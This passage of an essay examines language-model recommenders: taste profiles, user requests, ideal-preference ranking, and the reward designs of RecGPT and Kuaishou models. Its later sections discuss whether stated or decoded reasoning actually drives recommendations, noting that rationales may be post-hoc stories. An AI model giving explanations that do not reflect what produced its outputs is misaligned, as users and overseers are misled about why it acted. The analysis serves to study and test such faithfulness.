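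The profiles do contain information about individuals. When a language model had to rank five tracks, one of which the user later played, it scored 0.656 without a profile, 0.776 with the user's own profile and 0.477 with a stranger's. But listening data works well without a written profile, so predictive value alone is a weak reason to write one. Giving users control is a better reason, and Fazelnia and colleagues tested this by adding requests to the profiles. Requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of matching tracks in the top 20 from 56 to 74 percent. Requests for music to suit a situation, such as "music for falling asleep", shifted the recommendations even more.

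Requests to avoid something had the opposite effect. Adding "no electronic music" to a profile moved the recommendations toward electronic music. The system converts the profile into a list of numbers that mainly represents the topics it mentions, and the word "no" does little to change that list. If a shop processed Lin's request for no running shoes in the same way, it would show her more of them. Fazelnia and colleagues conclude that such requests need a separate step that reasons about them or filters items. For Lin, a rule that removes running shoes from the candidates would be enough.

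Another weakness is that the profile describes long-term taste, and Fazelnia and colleagues list short-term adaptation among its limitations. They regenerated profiles after three and seven days and found them almost unchanged, but about 95 percent of the input data had not changed either. The test shows that the profile is stable when a person's habits are stable, but not how quickly it would reflect a real change of taste. Someone who needs a fishing reel by Saturday can't wait long for the next rewrite. Rewriting may also weaken a request. In the steering test, adding a request to the end of an existing profile shifted recommendations more than having a language model rewrite the profile around it, yet the live system uses rewriting.

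All these tests were offline, so they don't show whether listeners were happier with the result. It is also unclear whether people consider machine-written profiles accurate. Sguerra, Lee and colleagues (2025) raised this question with researchers from the music service Deezer in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*. This matters because people who don't recognize themselves in a profile may not know where to begin correcting it.

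### Ranking by what people would ideally read

Requests and profiles depend on each user making an effort. A survey can also help users who don't take it, because a platform can train a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would feel about items. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this approach with news articles.

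The researchers first recruited 898 people to look at 52 social media posts about articles and rate how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to read it. They used these ratings to train two sets of models. Both sets took as input how inclined a person was to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. One set predicted the person's actual preferences for the remaining ten articles, and the other predicted their ideal preferences.

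In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 posts. Each then received one recommendation, which was the article the actual-preference models ranked highest for them, the article the ideal-preference models ranked highest, or a random article. The ideal-preference models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, and the actual-preference models a paternity scandal. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model recommended different articles. Apart from clicks, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

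| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Ranking by ideal preferences lowered the click-through rate by 12 percentage points, a 23 percent drop. A company that judged the two algorithms by click-through rate would have chosen the one that left people feeling worse off. It might also have given up some revenue, because people said they would pay 19 percent more per month for recommendations based on their ideals, though they might not actually have paid it.

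This is good evidence that the choice of training target matters, since the two kinds of model had the same information about each participant. It also counts against a strict version of the third view. Participants couldn't read or correct what the models had inferred about their ideals, yet they reported that the recommendations left them better off. Models trained on ideal preferences served people better, and that training required only other people's survey answers.

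The result is less certain to hold in daily use. Each person received one article and had to read it, even if they had chosen not to. The results were similar whether or not people had chosen to read the article, but on a real app most people would have skipped the ideal-preference article and gained nothing from it. A rating after one article on personal finance is also weak evidence of how people would feel after a month of such articles, when the half-point loss in enjoyment might matter more.

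### An agent between the user and the platform

With text controls, profiles and surveys, the platform still decides how to use what people tell it. An agent on the user's side takes control of the last step away from the platform. *InstructAgent* (Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, iAgent, as a "shield" between the user and the recommender.

The platform produces its ranked list as usual. The user gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language, and a language model works out what it needs to know to follow the instruction, searching outside sources if necessary. The agent then reorders the platform's list based on that knowledge, the user's history and the item descriptions. Because language models sometimes invent or drop items, the agent checks that the new list contains the same items as the old one and repeats the reordering if it doesn't.

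A more advanced version adds a separate memory for each user. To build it, the agent guesses which of two items the user chose, then sees the correct answer and any review the user wrote, and updates a written profile. It doesn't train on other people's behavior, so the habits of very active users can't distort the results for someone who shops twice a year. For each new instruction, the agent extracts only the relevant parts of the user's history and profile. For a request about fishing, it should ignore most of Lin's years of running gear purchases.

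Xu and colleagues tested the agent on four data sets from Amazon, Goodreads and Yelp. In each test, it had to pick out the item a user had chosen from a list that also contained nine random items. On Amazon books, the more advanced agent ranked the right item first 35.1 percent of the time, compared with 30.7 percent for the best existing method and 10 percent for random guessing. Its advantage over that method averaged 16.6 percent across the four data sets.

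The tests were easier than real use. A language model wrote the instructions from users' reviews of the items that the agent had to find. Xu and colleagues filtered out instructions that gave the answer away too easily, but the rest still described a need in hindsight, much like the rationales Kuaishou used for training. To test protection against advertising, they added items from an unrelated domain to the list, such as a film among books, and measured how well the agent pushed them down. Real advertising is harder to catch, because a shop would advertise running shoes to Lin, and an agent that has learned from her purchases could easily judge them relevant.

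An agent independent of the shop isn't meant to increase the shop's revenue, but its memory still relies on what the user chose, and it counts even a purchase she regrets as a correct answer. She therefore has to correct for this by telling the agent what she wants.

An agent that only reorders the platform's list also can't add a reel that isn't on it. In the Kuaishou system from *RecFlow*, an agent on the phone would have only six videos to rearrange. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) similarly notes that when a language model re-ranks a user's feed, the result may not reflect what the user asked for if the initial pool is too limited. *CTRL-Rec* therefore aims for language controls that influence retrieval from the start. In *AgentRecommender*, Sato (2026) instead has users build their own recommenders with language-model agents, which investigate options without needing extra data.

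Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a recommender's loyalty to its user matters. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) elicited people's preferences, then had them make choices with help from a personalized algorithm. In a later version, Schleef (2026) reported that people chose options of higher expected value with an algorithm that optimized only for their own utility than with a biased one. They were also willing to pay for better recommendations, though the amounts varied widely.

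### Silence, aspiration and strategy

A control helps only the people who use it, and many users may never open the settings page. One reason may be that people underestimate how much they could gain from a better algorithm, as participants did in Schleef's experiment. Spotify's taste profiles are too new to have settled patterns of use, so we can't yet tell whether enough people will use them.

Low use also means that a platform learns little when a user writes nothing. Suppose 5 percent of shoppers with Lin's history have decided to stop buying shoes. Of these, 10 percent write a note saying so, and 0.2 percent of the other shoppers write a similar note in a passing mood. If a shopper writes the note, the probability that she has decided to stop rises from 5 to about 72 percent. If she writes nothing, it falls only to 4.5 percent. The shop should take the note seriously, but it can't conclude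 that people who wrote nothing are happy with their recommendations. For them it needs surveys, or a better way to infer reflective interests from behavior.

Another objection is that stated wishes are often aspirational. People ask for documentaries but watch cartoons, so a service that took requests literally might cater to the person the user would like to be. The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues partly supports this objection, because people enjoyed the ideal-preference articles less. They still felt better off after reading them, though, so at least in the short run their stated ideals were not just a pose. But rating 52 posts in a row leaves little time to think, and some answers may have reflected what people thought they ought to want.

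A request can also go out of date, as Lin's would if she suddenly needed new shoes for a race. The shop could give the request an expiry date or ask her in spring whether it still applies. Either would preserve her control better than letting a few taps override the request, because those taps may be the behavior she asked the shop to ignore.

Both requests and behavior can be strategic. People may ask for more jazz than they want in order to push an algorithm that seems stuck, and a Spotify user might skip a song they enjoy so that the service doesn't fill their list with similar ones. In an experiment with 750 people and a custom music player, summarized in CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, participants changed their behavior to influence what came next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that those who expected personalized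 recommendations used "like" and "dislike" more and went through songs faster. Doubts about stated preferences on these grounds should therefore extend to behavior logs. A written request at least makes the user's purpose explicit, whereas a strategic skip looks like dislike.

### How much weight a request gets

A platform can collect a request, display it back to the user and still rank almost entirely by engagement. *CTRL-Rec* aims to balance the two, and a simple way to do this is to give each item *i* the score

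$$\text{score}_i = (1-w)\,e_i + w\,r_i$$

where *e* is the predicted chance of a tap, *r* measures how well the item fits the request, and *w* is the weight on the request. Suppose Lin asks for fishing gear and no running shoes. The shoes have a 12 percent chance of a tap and a fit of 0, and the reel has a 3 percent chance and a fit of 1. With *w* at 0.05, the shoes score 0.114 and the reel about 0.079, so the shoes still rank first. With *w* at 0.1, the reel wins by 0.127 to 0.108. The change happens at about 0.083, but Lin can't see the weight, and her settings page looks the same on either side of it.

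If the company sets *w* through A/B tests on clicks, it will tend to keep the weight low, because the version that shows Lin the shoes gets four times as many taps. The shop could also use her request to sell to her. Someone who writes "I'm saving for a race abroad" is a good customer for luggage and travel adapters, and a model trained on purchases could learn to recommend those while still showing her shoes.

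Users of a large platform can't easily check for this. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, says that several models together select videos and that the models and their inputs change frequently. So a request that noticeably changes the feed one month could have less effect the next. Outsiders could measure the effect by comparing recommendations with and without a request, as Fazelnia and colleagues did offline for Spotify, and repeating the test over time.

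Khambatta and colleagues expect companies to resist giving ideal preferences more weight because they profit from engagement. They suggest that policymakers give platforms incentives to disclose what their algorithms optimize and to let people set how often certain kinds of content appear. A frequency limit is easier to check than a general promise to consider requests. If Lin set running shoes to once a month and saw three pairs in a week, she would know that the shop had ignored her setting.

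## What the reasoning is trained to achieve

Lin's limit on running shoes would restrict a model that has already learned how to describe her. What it learned depends on its training signal, which is either the examples it imitates or the scores that make some outputs more likely than others. RecGPT's designers can reasonably claim that inferring motives serves Lin if training favors descriptions she would accept. If it favors whatever gets her to tap, the critics are right that a richer description of her mainly helps the shop pursue its old objective. If the signal never includes her own opinion, there is a case for letting her supply it.

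RecGPT is a good test case because its training signal changed twice in a year. V1 was trained to imitate examples that reviewers had approved. V2 was rewarded for predicting what shoppers did next, and V3 is rewarded for finding items that the ranking model predicts shoppers will click.

### Imitating approved examples

The team trained V1's interest model in three steps. First, they trained it on 16,300 examples covering 16 practice tasks, such as matching a search to a product category. Next, they used DeepSeek-R1, a language model built for step-by-step reasoning, to generate 90,000 sample outputs for the real task of inferring interests from a shopping history. People reviewed these and kept 19,000, which the team trained V1's model to reproduce. Finally, V1's model generated its own examples, and the team trained it further on 21,100 that passed review.

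Reviewers approved an interest if it seemed voluntary and the person's behavior strongly supported it. A tag had to match the stated interest, draw on the user's real profile and history, be specific, and describe a product that exists. The tag "embroidered silk pillowcase" failed because the model had linked it to an interest in skincare, and "smart coaster" failed because no such product exists. The filtering seems to have worked, since human raters passed a larger share of interests from the much cheaper model that Taobao deployed than the 70.0 percent they passed from DeepSeek-R1.

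Human review is slow, so the team trained a model judge on past human decisions and used it for much of the work. *RecGPT Technical Report* found that this judge agreed with people on 93.1 percent of tags but only 76.9 percent of interests. The judge's precision and recall imply that people had approved about 65 percent of the interests in the test, so a judge that approved everything would have scored only about 12 points lower. The same measures also imply that the judge approved about 39 percent of the interests that people rejected. Judging from a log whether someone pursues an interest voluntarily is much harder than checking whether a product exists.

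Even so, none of these steps rewards the interest model for getting clicks. It learns to write interests that a careful reader of the log would find plausible. Of these systems, this one comes closest to the designers' stated aim.

Every two weeks, the team also retrains the tag model on the clicks and purchases of the past 14 days. Another language model first removes actions that don't fit the user's interests or the season, because some clicks are accidents or responses to promotions. It then infers an interest and a reason for each remaining action, so these rationales, like Kuaishou's, come after the user's choice. To keep popular categories from dominating, the team uses at most two examples per category for each user.

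The filter could easily make the wrong choice for Lin. It would probably keep her tap on the discounted shoes in the training data because the tap fits the profile of a runner. But it might discard her purchase of a fishing reel as noise because it doesn't fit that profile, even though she came for the reel.

### Comparing answers within a group

A model trained by imitation can't learn which of two acceptable answers works better with shoppers. The team listed this reliance on fixed examples among V1's limitations and planned to use reinforcement learning on user feedback, with engagement, sales and long-term platform health as possible objectives.

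V2, V3 and both of Kuaishou's reasoning models use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each user, the model writes a group of *G* different answers. A formula gives each answer a reward *R*, and the training process compares that reward with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R_k$$

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose the model writes four sets of tags for Lin, with rewards of 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the first set becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two stay about as likely as before. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from Lin's case. OneReason also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A separate penalty keeps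 the model close to its starting version, which makes it harder to get rewards with strange outputs.

GRPO doesn't define what counts as a good answer, so it would work just as well with a reward based on Lin's considered opinion of her tags a month later.

### V2 rewards what shoppers do next

Before reinforcement learning, the team trained V2's expert models on examples with exactly 15 target tags each. OpenAI's GPT-4 selected the tags from the product categories a shopper went on to interact with, keeping those that matched the persona. If there were fewer than 15, GPT-4 generated the rest to suit the shopper, so the training data only partly reflected what people did.

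The main reward in the next stage is recall, which measures what share of the categories a shopper later interacted with are covered by the tags. If Lin goes on to interact with running shoes, fishing reels, fishing line and phone cases, and the tags cover the first two, recall is 0.5. Every category has the same weight, so a tag for shoes she taps on impulse raises recall as much as a tag for the reel.

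Three more scores measure the quality of the tags. The alignment score comes from a reward model trained on graded examples. Diversity measures how much the tags differ in meaning. The length score gives full marks to tags of 6 to 11 words and half marks to slightly shorter or longer ones. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* combines the four as follows:

$$R = R_{\text{recall}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{align} \ge \tau_a] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{div} \ge \tau_d] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{len} \ge \tau_l]$$

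Each 𝟙 term equals 1 if the score reaches its threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so the model is rewarded for recall only if all three scores reach their thresholds. When the team added the scores together instead, the model traded recall for gains on easy goals such as diversity, and its hit rate fell below that of the version without reinforcement learning.

The grades behind the alignment score come from a panel of model judges. A separate judge checks the tags against each of V1's four criteria, and a "senior reviewer" model combines the results into a grade of superior, average or bad. Any serious failure makes the grade bad. To train the judges, the team made some bad examples automatically by pairing tags with the wrong shopper, and people labeled the subtler cases. The panel agreed with people 82.5 percent of the time on which tags were superior, barely more than a single judge did (82.1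 percent). Because the panel is too slow to run throughout training, the team used its grades to train the reward model, which outputs a number between 0 and 1.

### V3 rewards what the ranking model expects

V3 keeps the three thresholds but replaces recall. The system retrieves items with the model's tags, has Taobao's production ranking model score each one, and averages the 100 highest click scores:

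$$r_{\text{click}} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} s_k, \qquad R = r_{\text{click}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{align} \ge \tau_a] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{div} \ge \tau_d] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{len} \ge \tau_l]$$

Here *s* is the predicted click score of an item. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* gives two reasons for the change. First, hit-based rewards are often identical within a group. If Lin interacts with one category and all four sets of tags miss it, every reward is 0 and GRPO gets no training signal. Click scores of 0.060, 0.064, 0.064 and 0.068 would still separate the best set from the worst. Second, tags can do well in an offline test but have little effect if the ranking model places their items too low for anyone to see. Using the ranking model's scores trains V3 to find items that will reach the page.

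Both are sound engineering reasons, and the new reward has another advantage. Recall depends on what the shopper did, which depends on what the page showed. If the page never showed Lin a reel, V2 might get no reward for suggesting one, but V3 can get some because the ranking model also scores items she has never seen.

But the change moves the system toward what the critics fear. The team had complained that recommenders "learn clicks from clicks". In V3, clicks train the ranking model, the ranking model's scores train the reasoning model, and the resulting page produces the next clicks. V2 at least compared its inferences with something Lin had done, possibly a purchase, whereas V3 compares them with another model's estimate of what she will tap. By the team's own argument about popularity, a reward based on click scores should also pull the tags toward bestsellers unless the thresholds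 prevent it.

### Why alignment is a floor

To see how much the thresholds can matter, suppose V3 writes three sets of tags for Lin. All three pass the diversity and length checks, and the alignment threshold is 0.70.

| Output | Click score | Alignment score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.068 | 0.71 | 0.068 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.95 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.69 | 0 |

C has by far the highest click score but gets no reward because its alignment score is just below the 0.70 threshold. A gets a higher reward than B, although B's tags are much better by the annotators' standard. If A and B were the only outputs in a group, the average reward would be 0.064, and GRPO would make A more likely and B less likely. Once an output reaches 0.70, better alignment adds no reward, so training then favors higher click scores.

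A threshold is still useful because it prevents extra clicks from making up for poor tags. If the team had instead multiplied the click score by the alignment score, C would have won with 0.062, ahead of B with 0.057 and A with 0.048. The result also depends on where the team sets the threshold. At 0.90, only B would pass.

In RecGPT, "alignment" refers to annotators' standards for a good tag, which should be relevant, consistent with the shopper's record, specific and real. Elsewhere in AI research, the word often refers to whether a system does what people really want. The tag "cushioned marathon running shoes" would do well on all four standards for Lin. She has unworn shoes at home and has resolved to stop buying more, but none of the standards covers that, and the annotators couldn't know it.

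The score is also an average over all the tags in an output, so an output can pass with a poor tag in it. For example, nine tags at 0.75 and one at 0.30 average 0.705, which is enough to pass.

### Kuaishou rewards traces that lead to the right item

OneRec-Think's reward has no quality threshold. The model writes 16 reasoning traces for each user and generates 32 candidate items from each trace. Liu and colleagues then compare the codes of every candidate with those of the item the user chose next, and reward the trace for its best candidate:

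$$R(\tau) = \max_{\hat{s} \in \mathcal{B}(\tau)} \; \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}[\hat{s}^{\,l} = s^{\,l}]$$

Here 𝓑 is the set of 32 candidates, *s* is the item the user chose, and *l* runs over that item's codes. Each item at Kuaishou has three codes. An exact match earns 3, and a candidate that shares only the first two codes earns 2. Liu and colleagues give partial credit because most traces never lead to the exact item, so rewarding only exact matches would usually give the whole group a reward of 0. Using the best of the 32 candidates also allows for the possibility that several items suit a person equally well.

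Suppose Lin taps on shoes with the codes (10, 21, 35). One reasoning trace describes her as a committed runner, and its best candidate, (10, 21, 40), gets a reward of 2. Another correctly describes her as shopping for a present, but its candidates are all fishing gear and get a reward of 0. Training makes the first kind of trace more likely, even though the second describes her intent more accurately. If she had bought the fishing reel without tapping on the shoes, the second trace would have gotten a higher reward.

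OneReason's reward requires an exact match but adds a bonus for variety. As *OneReason Technical Report* describes it, the model generates *K* items from each trace, and each item earns

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{item} \in \mathcal{C}^+] \cdot \frac{m-1}{K-1}$$

The set 𝒞⁺ contains the items the user went on to engage with, and *m* is the number of different first codes among the *K* items. The first code gives the broad type of content. Suppose a trace for Lin leads to eight items, one of which is the reel she buys. If the eight have five different first codes, the reel earns 4/7, or about 0.57. If all eight are fishing reels with the same first code, it earns nothing. A model that correctly concluded that Lin wanted only a reel would therefore earn more by including some other products. This makes sense for a feed, where people often have several interests at once, but it discourages the model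 from acting on a single clear purpose.

Exact matches are rare, so the team generates many items from each trace to get enough signal. This takes less compute than writing a new trace for each item. The team also gives misses less weight in training, because so many of them could destabilize the model. Rejection sampling and distillation later combine the four specialists, and have the same goal because the specialists learned from these rewards. Distillation concentrates on the traces where the model and specialist disagree most.

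The table compares how Lin's tap on the discounted shoes would affect training if her shop used each system.

| System | Main training signal | Effect of the tap |
|---|---|---|
| RecGPT-V1, interests | Examples approved by people or a model judge | None if she leaves the page quickly, because the model never receives the tap |
| RecGPT-V1, tags | Approved examples, then recent clicks and purchases | Probably becomes a training example, because shoes fit her profile |
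| RecGPT-V2 | Recall of later interactions | Favors tags for running shoes |
| RecGPT-V3 | Click scores from the ranking model | Adds to the evidence from which the ranking model learns to score shoes |
| OneRec-Think | Codes that match the next item | Favors traces that lead to running shoes |
| OneReason | Exact match with a later item, times variety | Favors traces that lead to these shoes among varied items |

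### How far thresholds and judges limit the drift

The RecGPT team could reply that this overstates the influence of clicks. V3 gets no reward for tags that retrieve very clickable items but don't fit the persona, and people set the standard for what fits. Its reasoning model also starts from supervised training on another model's reasoning, and GRPO penalizes it for moving far from that starting point. Clicks also often reflect what people want. When Jun, the figurine collector, went to the shop because his kettle had broken, the item he was most likely to click was also the one he would endorse.

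This reply answers the simpler objections. An output like C, or one that recommended the same bestseller to everyone, should fail on alignment or diversity. The reply is weaker in the cases critics care about most, where the tempting item fits the person's record perfectly. A tag for limited-edition figurines would pass because it is relevant to Jun's collecting, consistent with his purchases, specific and real. A tag for a jacket repair kit could also pass. The choice between them would then depend on the click score, which is 12 percent for the figurine and 5 percent for the kit.

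People also do less of the checking over time. V2's team describes a cycle in which the model writes tags, model judges grade them, and the grades train the next reward model, without regular new human annotation. V1's team had warned that model judges go out of date as products and shoppers change, and it planned new expert reviews at major updates. A judge's mistakes matter more once its grades are used in training, because a poor tag that the judge wrongly approves can earn the full click reward.

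The company sets the standards. V1's team lists changes in business strategy among the reasons a judge may need retraining. Human involvement therefore doesn't make the check independent of commercial goals, even if every annotator is conscientious.

A better check would be to ask some Taobao shoppers a week later whether they were glad to have seen an item. Taobao could train the reward model on their answers, much as Khambatta and colleagues trained models on readers' ideal preferences. The alignment score would then partly measure reflective interest, but A would still beat B as long as clicks remained the main reward.

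The team could also swap the roles of the two scores, requiring a click score of at least 0.05 and using the alignment score as the reward. B would then earn the highest reward, 0.95, compared with 0.71 for A and 0.69 for C. V2 already trains its written explanations in roughly this way, with annotators' preferences as the main reward and diversity as a threshold. In the invented example, choosing B over A would lower the shop's expected click score by about 12 percent.

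## Whether the stated reasoning drives the recommendation

Training can reward both accurate descriptions of Lin and recommendations she is likely to tap without making the descriptions determine the recommendations. In RecGPT-V3, the item tags clearly affect the recommendations because the system searches the catalog with them. The effect of the reasoning before the tags is less clear. The model could write that Lin is shopping for a present and then produce the same tags it would have produced from her clicks alone.

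All three views assume that the stated intent affects the recommendations. If it doesn't, an accurate account of Lin's motives can't help the system serve her better, as RecGPT's designers hope it will. It can't strengthen engagement optimization either, although the model may still have learned her weaknesses without stating them. And if Lin corrects the account, she will get the same page as before.

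Three questions are easy to confuse: whether reasoning improves predictions, whether it is true of the user, and whether it causes the output. Suppose Lin is shopping for a fishing reel as a present for her father. A reasoning trace that describes her as having taken up fishing is false, but it could still lead the model to recommend the reel. If the trace instead correctly includes the present for her father, the model might still recommend running shoes.

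### Accuracy with and without reasoning

The table draws on *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report*, in which the RecGPT team measured how V3's predictions changed with added reasoning. The hit rate is the share of users' later clicks that the model's top 30 predictions captured, counted by product category. The last column gives the average click-through rate of the top 100 items that the system retrieved with the model's output.

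| Version of the model | Hit rate | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 30.50% | 6.24% |
| Written reasoning | 35.08% | 6.38% |
| Latent tokens | 34.62% | 6.49% |
| Latent tokens and reinforcement learning | 36.93% | 6.79% |

Written reasoning raised the hit rate by 15 percent, and compressing the traces into latent tokens preserved about nine-tenths of that gain. But only the version with written reasoning had extra training on the output of DeepSeek-V3.2, so the gain may come partly from that training. A fairer test would train both versions on DeepSeek's tags and give only one of them the traces.

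The team also switched on the built-in reasoning of Qwen3-14B, the model underlying V3, without extra training, and the hit rate rose only from 22.76 to 23.47 percent. The team concludes that reasoning needs training on the task before it helps much. The figures would also fit a model that gains mostly from the training and only a little from the reasoning. The last row of the table doesn't show which explanation is right, because reinforcement learning can change how the model chooses tags as well as how it reasons.

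Kuaishou's models allow a more direct comparison because they can either write out their reasoning before recommending items (thinking mode) or name items directly (non-thinking mode). At first, thinking mode gave OneRec-Think and OpenOneRec no significant advantage, and *Why Thinking Hurts* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) found that it could reduce OpenOneRec's recommendation quality by up to 25 percent. Once the model has written its reasoning, it relies more on that text and less on the item codes in the user's history, especially when the reasoning is long. The reasoning was therefore affecting the recommendations, but making them worse. Shortening the reasoning and correcting for its influence during prediction made thinking mode better than non-thinking mode.

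OneReason improved the training instead. Kuaishou's team improved how well the model interpreted item codes and trained a specialist for each domain. Thinking mode then beat non-thinking mode on several of the company's benchmarks.

The same experiments also complicate the case for written reasoning. *OneReason Technical Report* compares models trained on the same number of tokens, with and without reasoning traces in the data. In several domains, training on traces improved the model even in non-thinking mode, when it wrote no trace. The team says it can't yet tell whether the model had learned to reason silently, had absorbed a compressed form of the traces, or both. Either way, explanations in the training data can help shape a recommendation that comes with no explanation for Lin to inspect or correct.

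Tests by other teams also gave mixed results. He and colleagues trained a small model on seven kinds of written rationale for Amazon beauty products, before any reinforcement learning. None beat training on the next item alone, which put the right item in the top five 5.33 percent of the time, compared with 5.26 percent for the best rationales. Free-form rationales from the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than those from the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 4.22 against 5.20 percent.

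By contrast, *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (2026) describes a model trained with rationales that then predicted items with or without writing one first. Writing the rationale first made recommendations more accurate in both domains tested. This is better evidence than V3's ablation because training was the same in both conditions. However, skipping the rationale also departed from the format the model had learned, which could explain some of the difference.

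### Measuring the gain from each sentence

Comparing whole systems doesn't show which parts of a trace help. GainReason, a training method from November 2026, measures the contribution of each sentence. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation*, point out that a well-trained recommender can often predict the right item without reasoning, so a correct prediction after a trace doesn't show that the trace helped. They therefore calculate how much each sentence changes the probability of the item the user went on to choose:

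$$\ell_j = \frac{1}{L}\log P(s_{n+1} \mid H, \tau_{\le j}), \qquad g_j = \ell_j - \ell_{j-1}$$

Here *H* is the user's history, τ with its subscript is the first *j* sentences of the trace, and *s* is the chosen item, whose ID has *L* codes. The predictive gain *g* is positive if sentence *j* makes that item more likely.

Suppose the model gives the reel a probability of 0.04 from Lin's history alone. It then writes that she is probably buying a present for someone who fishes, and the probability rises sixfold to 0.24. With three codes per item, the sentence has a gain of (log 6)/3, or about 0.60.

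Li and colleagues calculate all the gains in a single pass, which avoids processing the same history again for each one. They add several copies of the chosen item's codes after the trace and let each copy draw on only the history and the sentences up to a certain point. Each training step takes only about 1 percent longer than with OneRec-Think's method.

Training makes sentences with above-average gains more likely. If the whole trace has a gain near zero, the trace could contain nothing useful, or the model could be failing to use it. When the total is between −0.1 and 0.1, training also includes extra work on predicting the item from the trace, with the most weight on totals closest to zero.

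Switching on reasoning improved GainReason's accuracy by an average of 5.8 percent on Amazon's industrial and scientific products, 2.3 percent on Amazon's films and television shows, and 7.4 percent on Yelp businesses. Models that learned from rewards for the final recommendation, including a version of OneRec-Think, gained less. Reasoning often made them less accurate on films and television shows. During training on the industrial products, about as many of the sentences in their reasoning lowered the probability of the right item as raised it.

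The effect of reasoning is clearest in the film results. Without reasoning, GainReason put the right film in its top five 5.25 percent of the time, compared with 5.28 percent for a rival method, Evo-Rec. With reasoning, GainReason rose to 5.41 percent and Evo-Rec fell to 5.26 percent. GainReason's lead therefore came from the reasoning rather than from a better underlying predictor. These were small models trained on public data, so the size of the gain may not carry over to Kuaishou or Taobao.

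Li and colleagues also compared what the models wrote about one user's film history. OneRec-Think correctly identified Disney films and family animation, but it misidentified some of the films in the history and treated the film to be predicted as one the user had already chosen. These errors lowered the probability of the right film, which did not make the top ten. GainReason's trace was more specific and closer to the history, and GainReason ranked the film in its top three. This is only one case, and the team had retrained OneRec-Think for the comparison, so the comparison doesn't show how often Kuaishou's own system makes such errors.

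Some of the correct sentences in OneRec-Think's trace did not raise the probability of the right film. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had inferred a preference accurately but failed to turn it into a prediction. This would frustrate a user like Lin, who could read an accurate description of herself, find nothing to correct, and still get poor recommendations.

A positive gain doesn't make a sentence true, either. Suppose Lin taps the discounted shoes, so they become the item to predict. The sentence about a present lowers their probability from 0.06 to 0.012, so its gain is (log 0.2)/3, or about −0.54. Training would now discourage the sentence, even though it is as true as before.

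Low gains can also be misleading because, as *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) notes, a trace can add little when the history already makes the item easy to predict. If Lin's searches had raised the reel's probability to 0.9 before the model wrote anything, even a perfect trace could gain only about 0.04, so a true account of her purpose would look almost useless.

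### What a decoded rationale can show

Predictive gain at least measures the effect of text that the model has written. RecGPT-V3 normally uses only latent tokens, but produces a readable rationale on request. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* calls this rationale "faithful". The team argues that the tokens must preserve the reasoning because V3 was trained to reconstruct written traces from them.

However, the model that reconstructs the trace also receives the shopper's persona, her clicks and the final tags. With that information, a capable language model could explain almost any result. It can cite Lin's recent searches to explain tags for fishing reels, or years of purchases to explain tags for running shoes. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) discusses a similar problem in language models that judge recommendations, where a model can write a coherent, factual argument for either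 outcome from the same history.

In one of V3's production cases, the reconstructed reasoning is an accurate summary, but the decoder could have copied most of it from the input. According to the shopper's persona, she needs to balance fashion with practicality and prefers a comfortable, minimalist style with some attention to design. The reasoning repeats this almost word for word, then lists bags from her click history.

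The latent tokens may contribute even less than the word "reconstruction" implies. They are fixed vocabulary entries, the same for every shopper. According to the report's appendix, the decoder gets a new instruction, the shopper's data, the row of latent tokens and the tags. The only information the row adds is how many tokens it contains, so anything specific to the shopper must come from her data or the tags.

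The rationale could still be right, because the same trained model processes the same history in both runs. Its internal states at the latent tokens may therefore be similar each time and may reflect what led to the tags. But the reconstruction task can't establish this, because it rewards the model for restoring DeepSeek's text, and the reasons in that text may not be why V3 produced its tags. The reinforcement learning that follows rewards the tags, and the report doesn't describe anything in that stage that would keep the tokens tied to the original text.

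The team could check the decoder by giving it Lin's history with false tags. If its rationale for camping stoves sounded as confident as its rationale for reels, it would be generating explanations for whatever tags it received. The team could also replace the latent tokens with meaningless filler to test whether they contribute to the rationale at all.

To test whether the latent tokens influence the choice, engineers could replace the internal states at those tokens in Lin's run with states from another shopper's run and see whether her tags change. None of V3's published experiments does this. The version with latent tokens has good hit rates, but PauseRec also improved its predictions with pause tokens that had no explanation attached.

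Rewarding better recommendations wouldn't necessarily make a model rely on its stated reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, found this limitation in general language models. It also reports that training on examples made reasoning traces look more thorough, with more concrete steps, explicit calculations and varied wording. An annotator judging V3's rationales by their appearance could easily mistake such improvements for evidence that the reasoning affected the recommendation.

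### Changing the intent and observing the items

To find out whether a stated intent drives the recommendation, an experimenter has to change the intent, keep the user's history the same, and see whether the recommended items change. In Lin's case, the experimenter could change "she is shopping for someone who fishes" to "she is replacing her running shoes".

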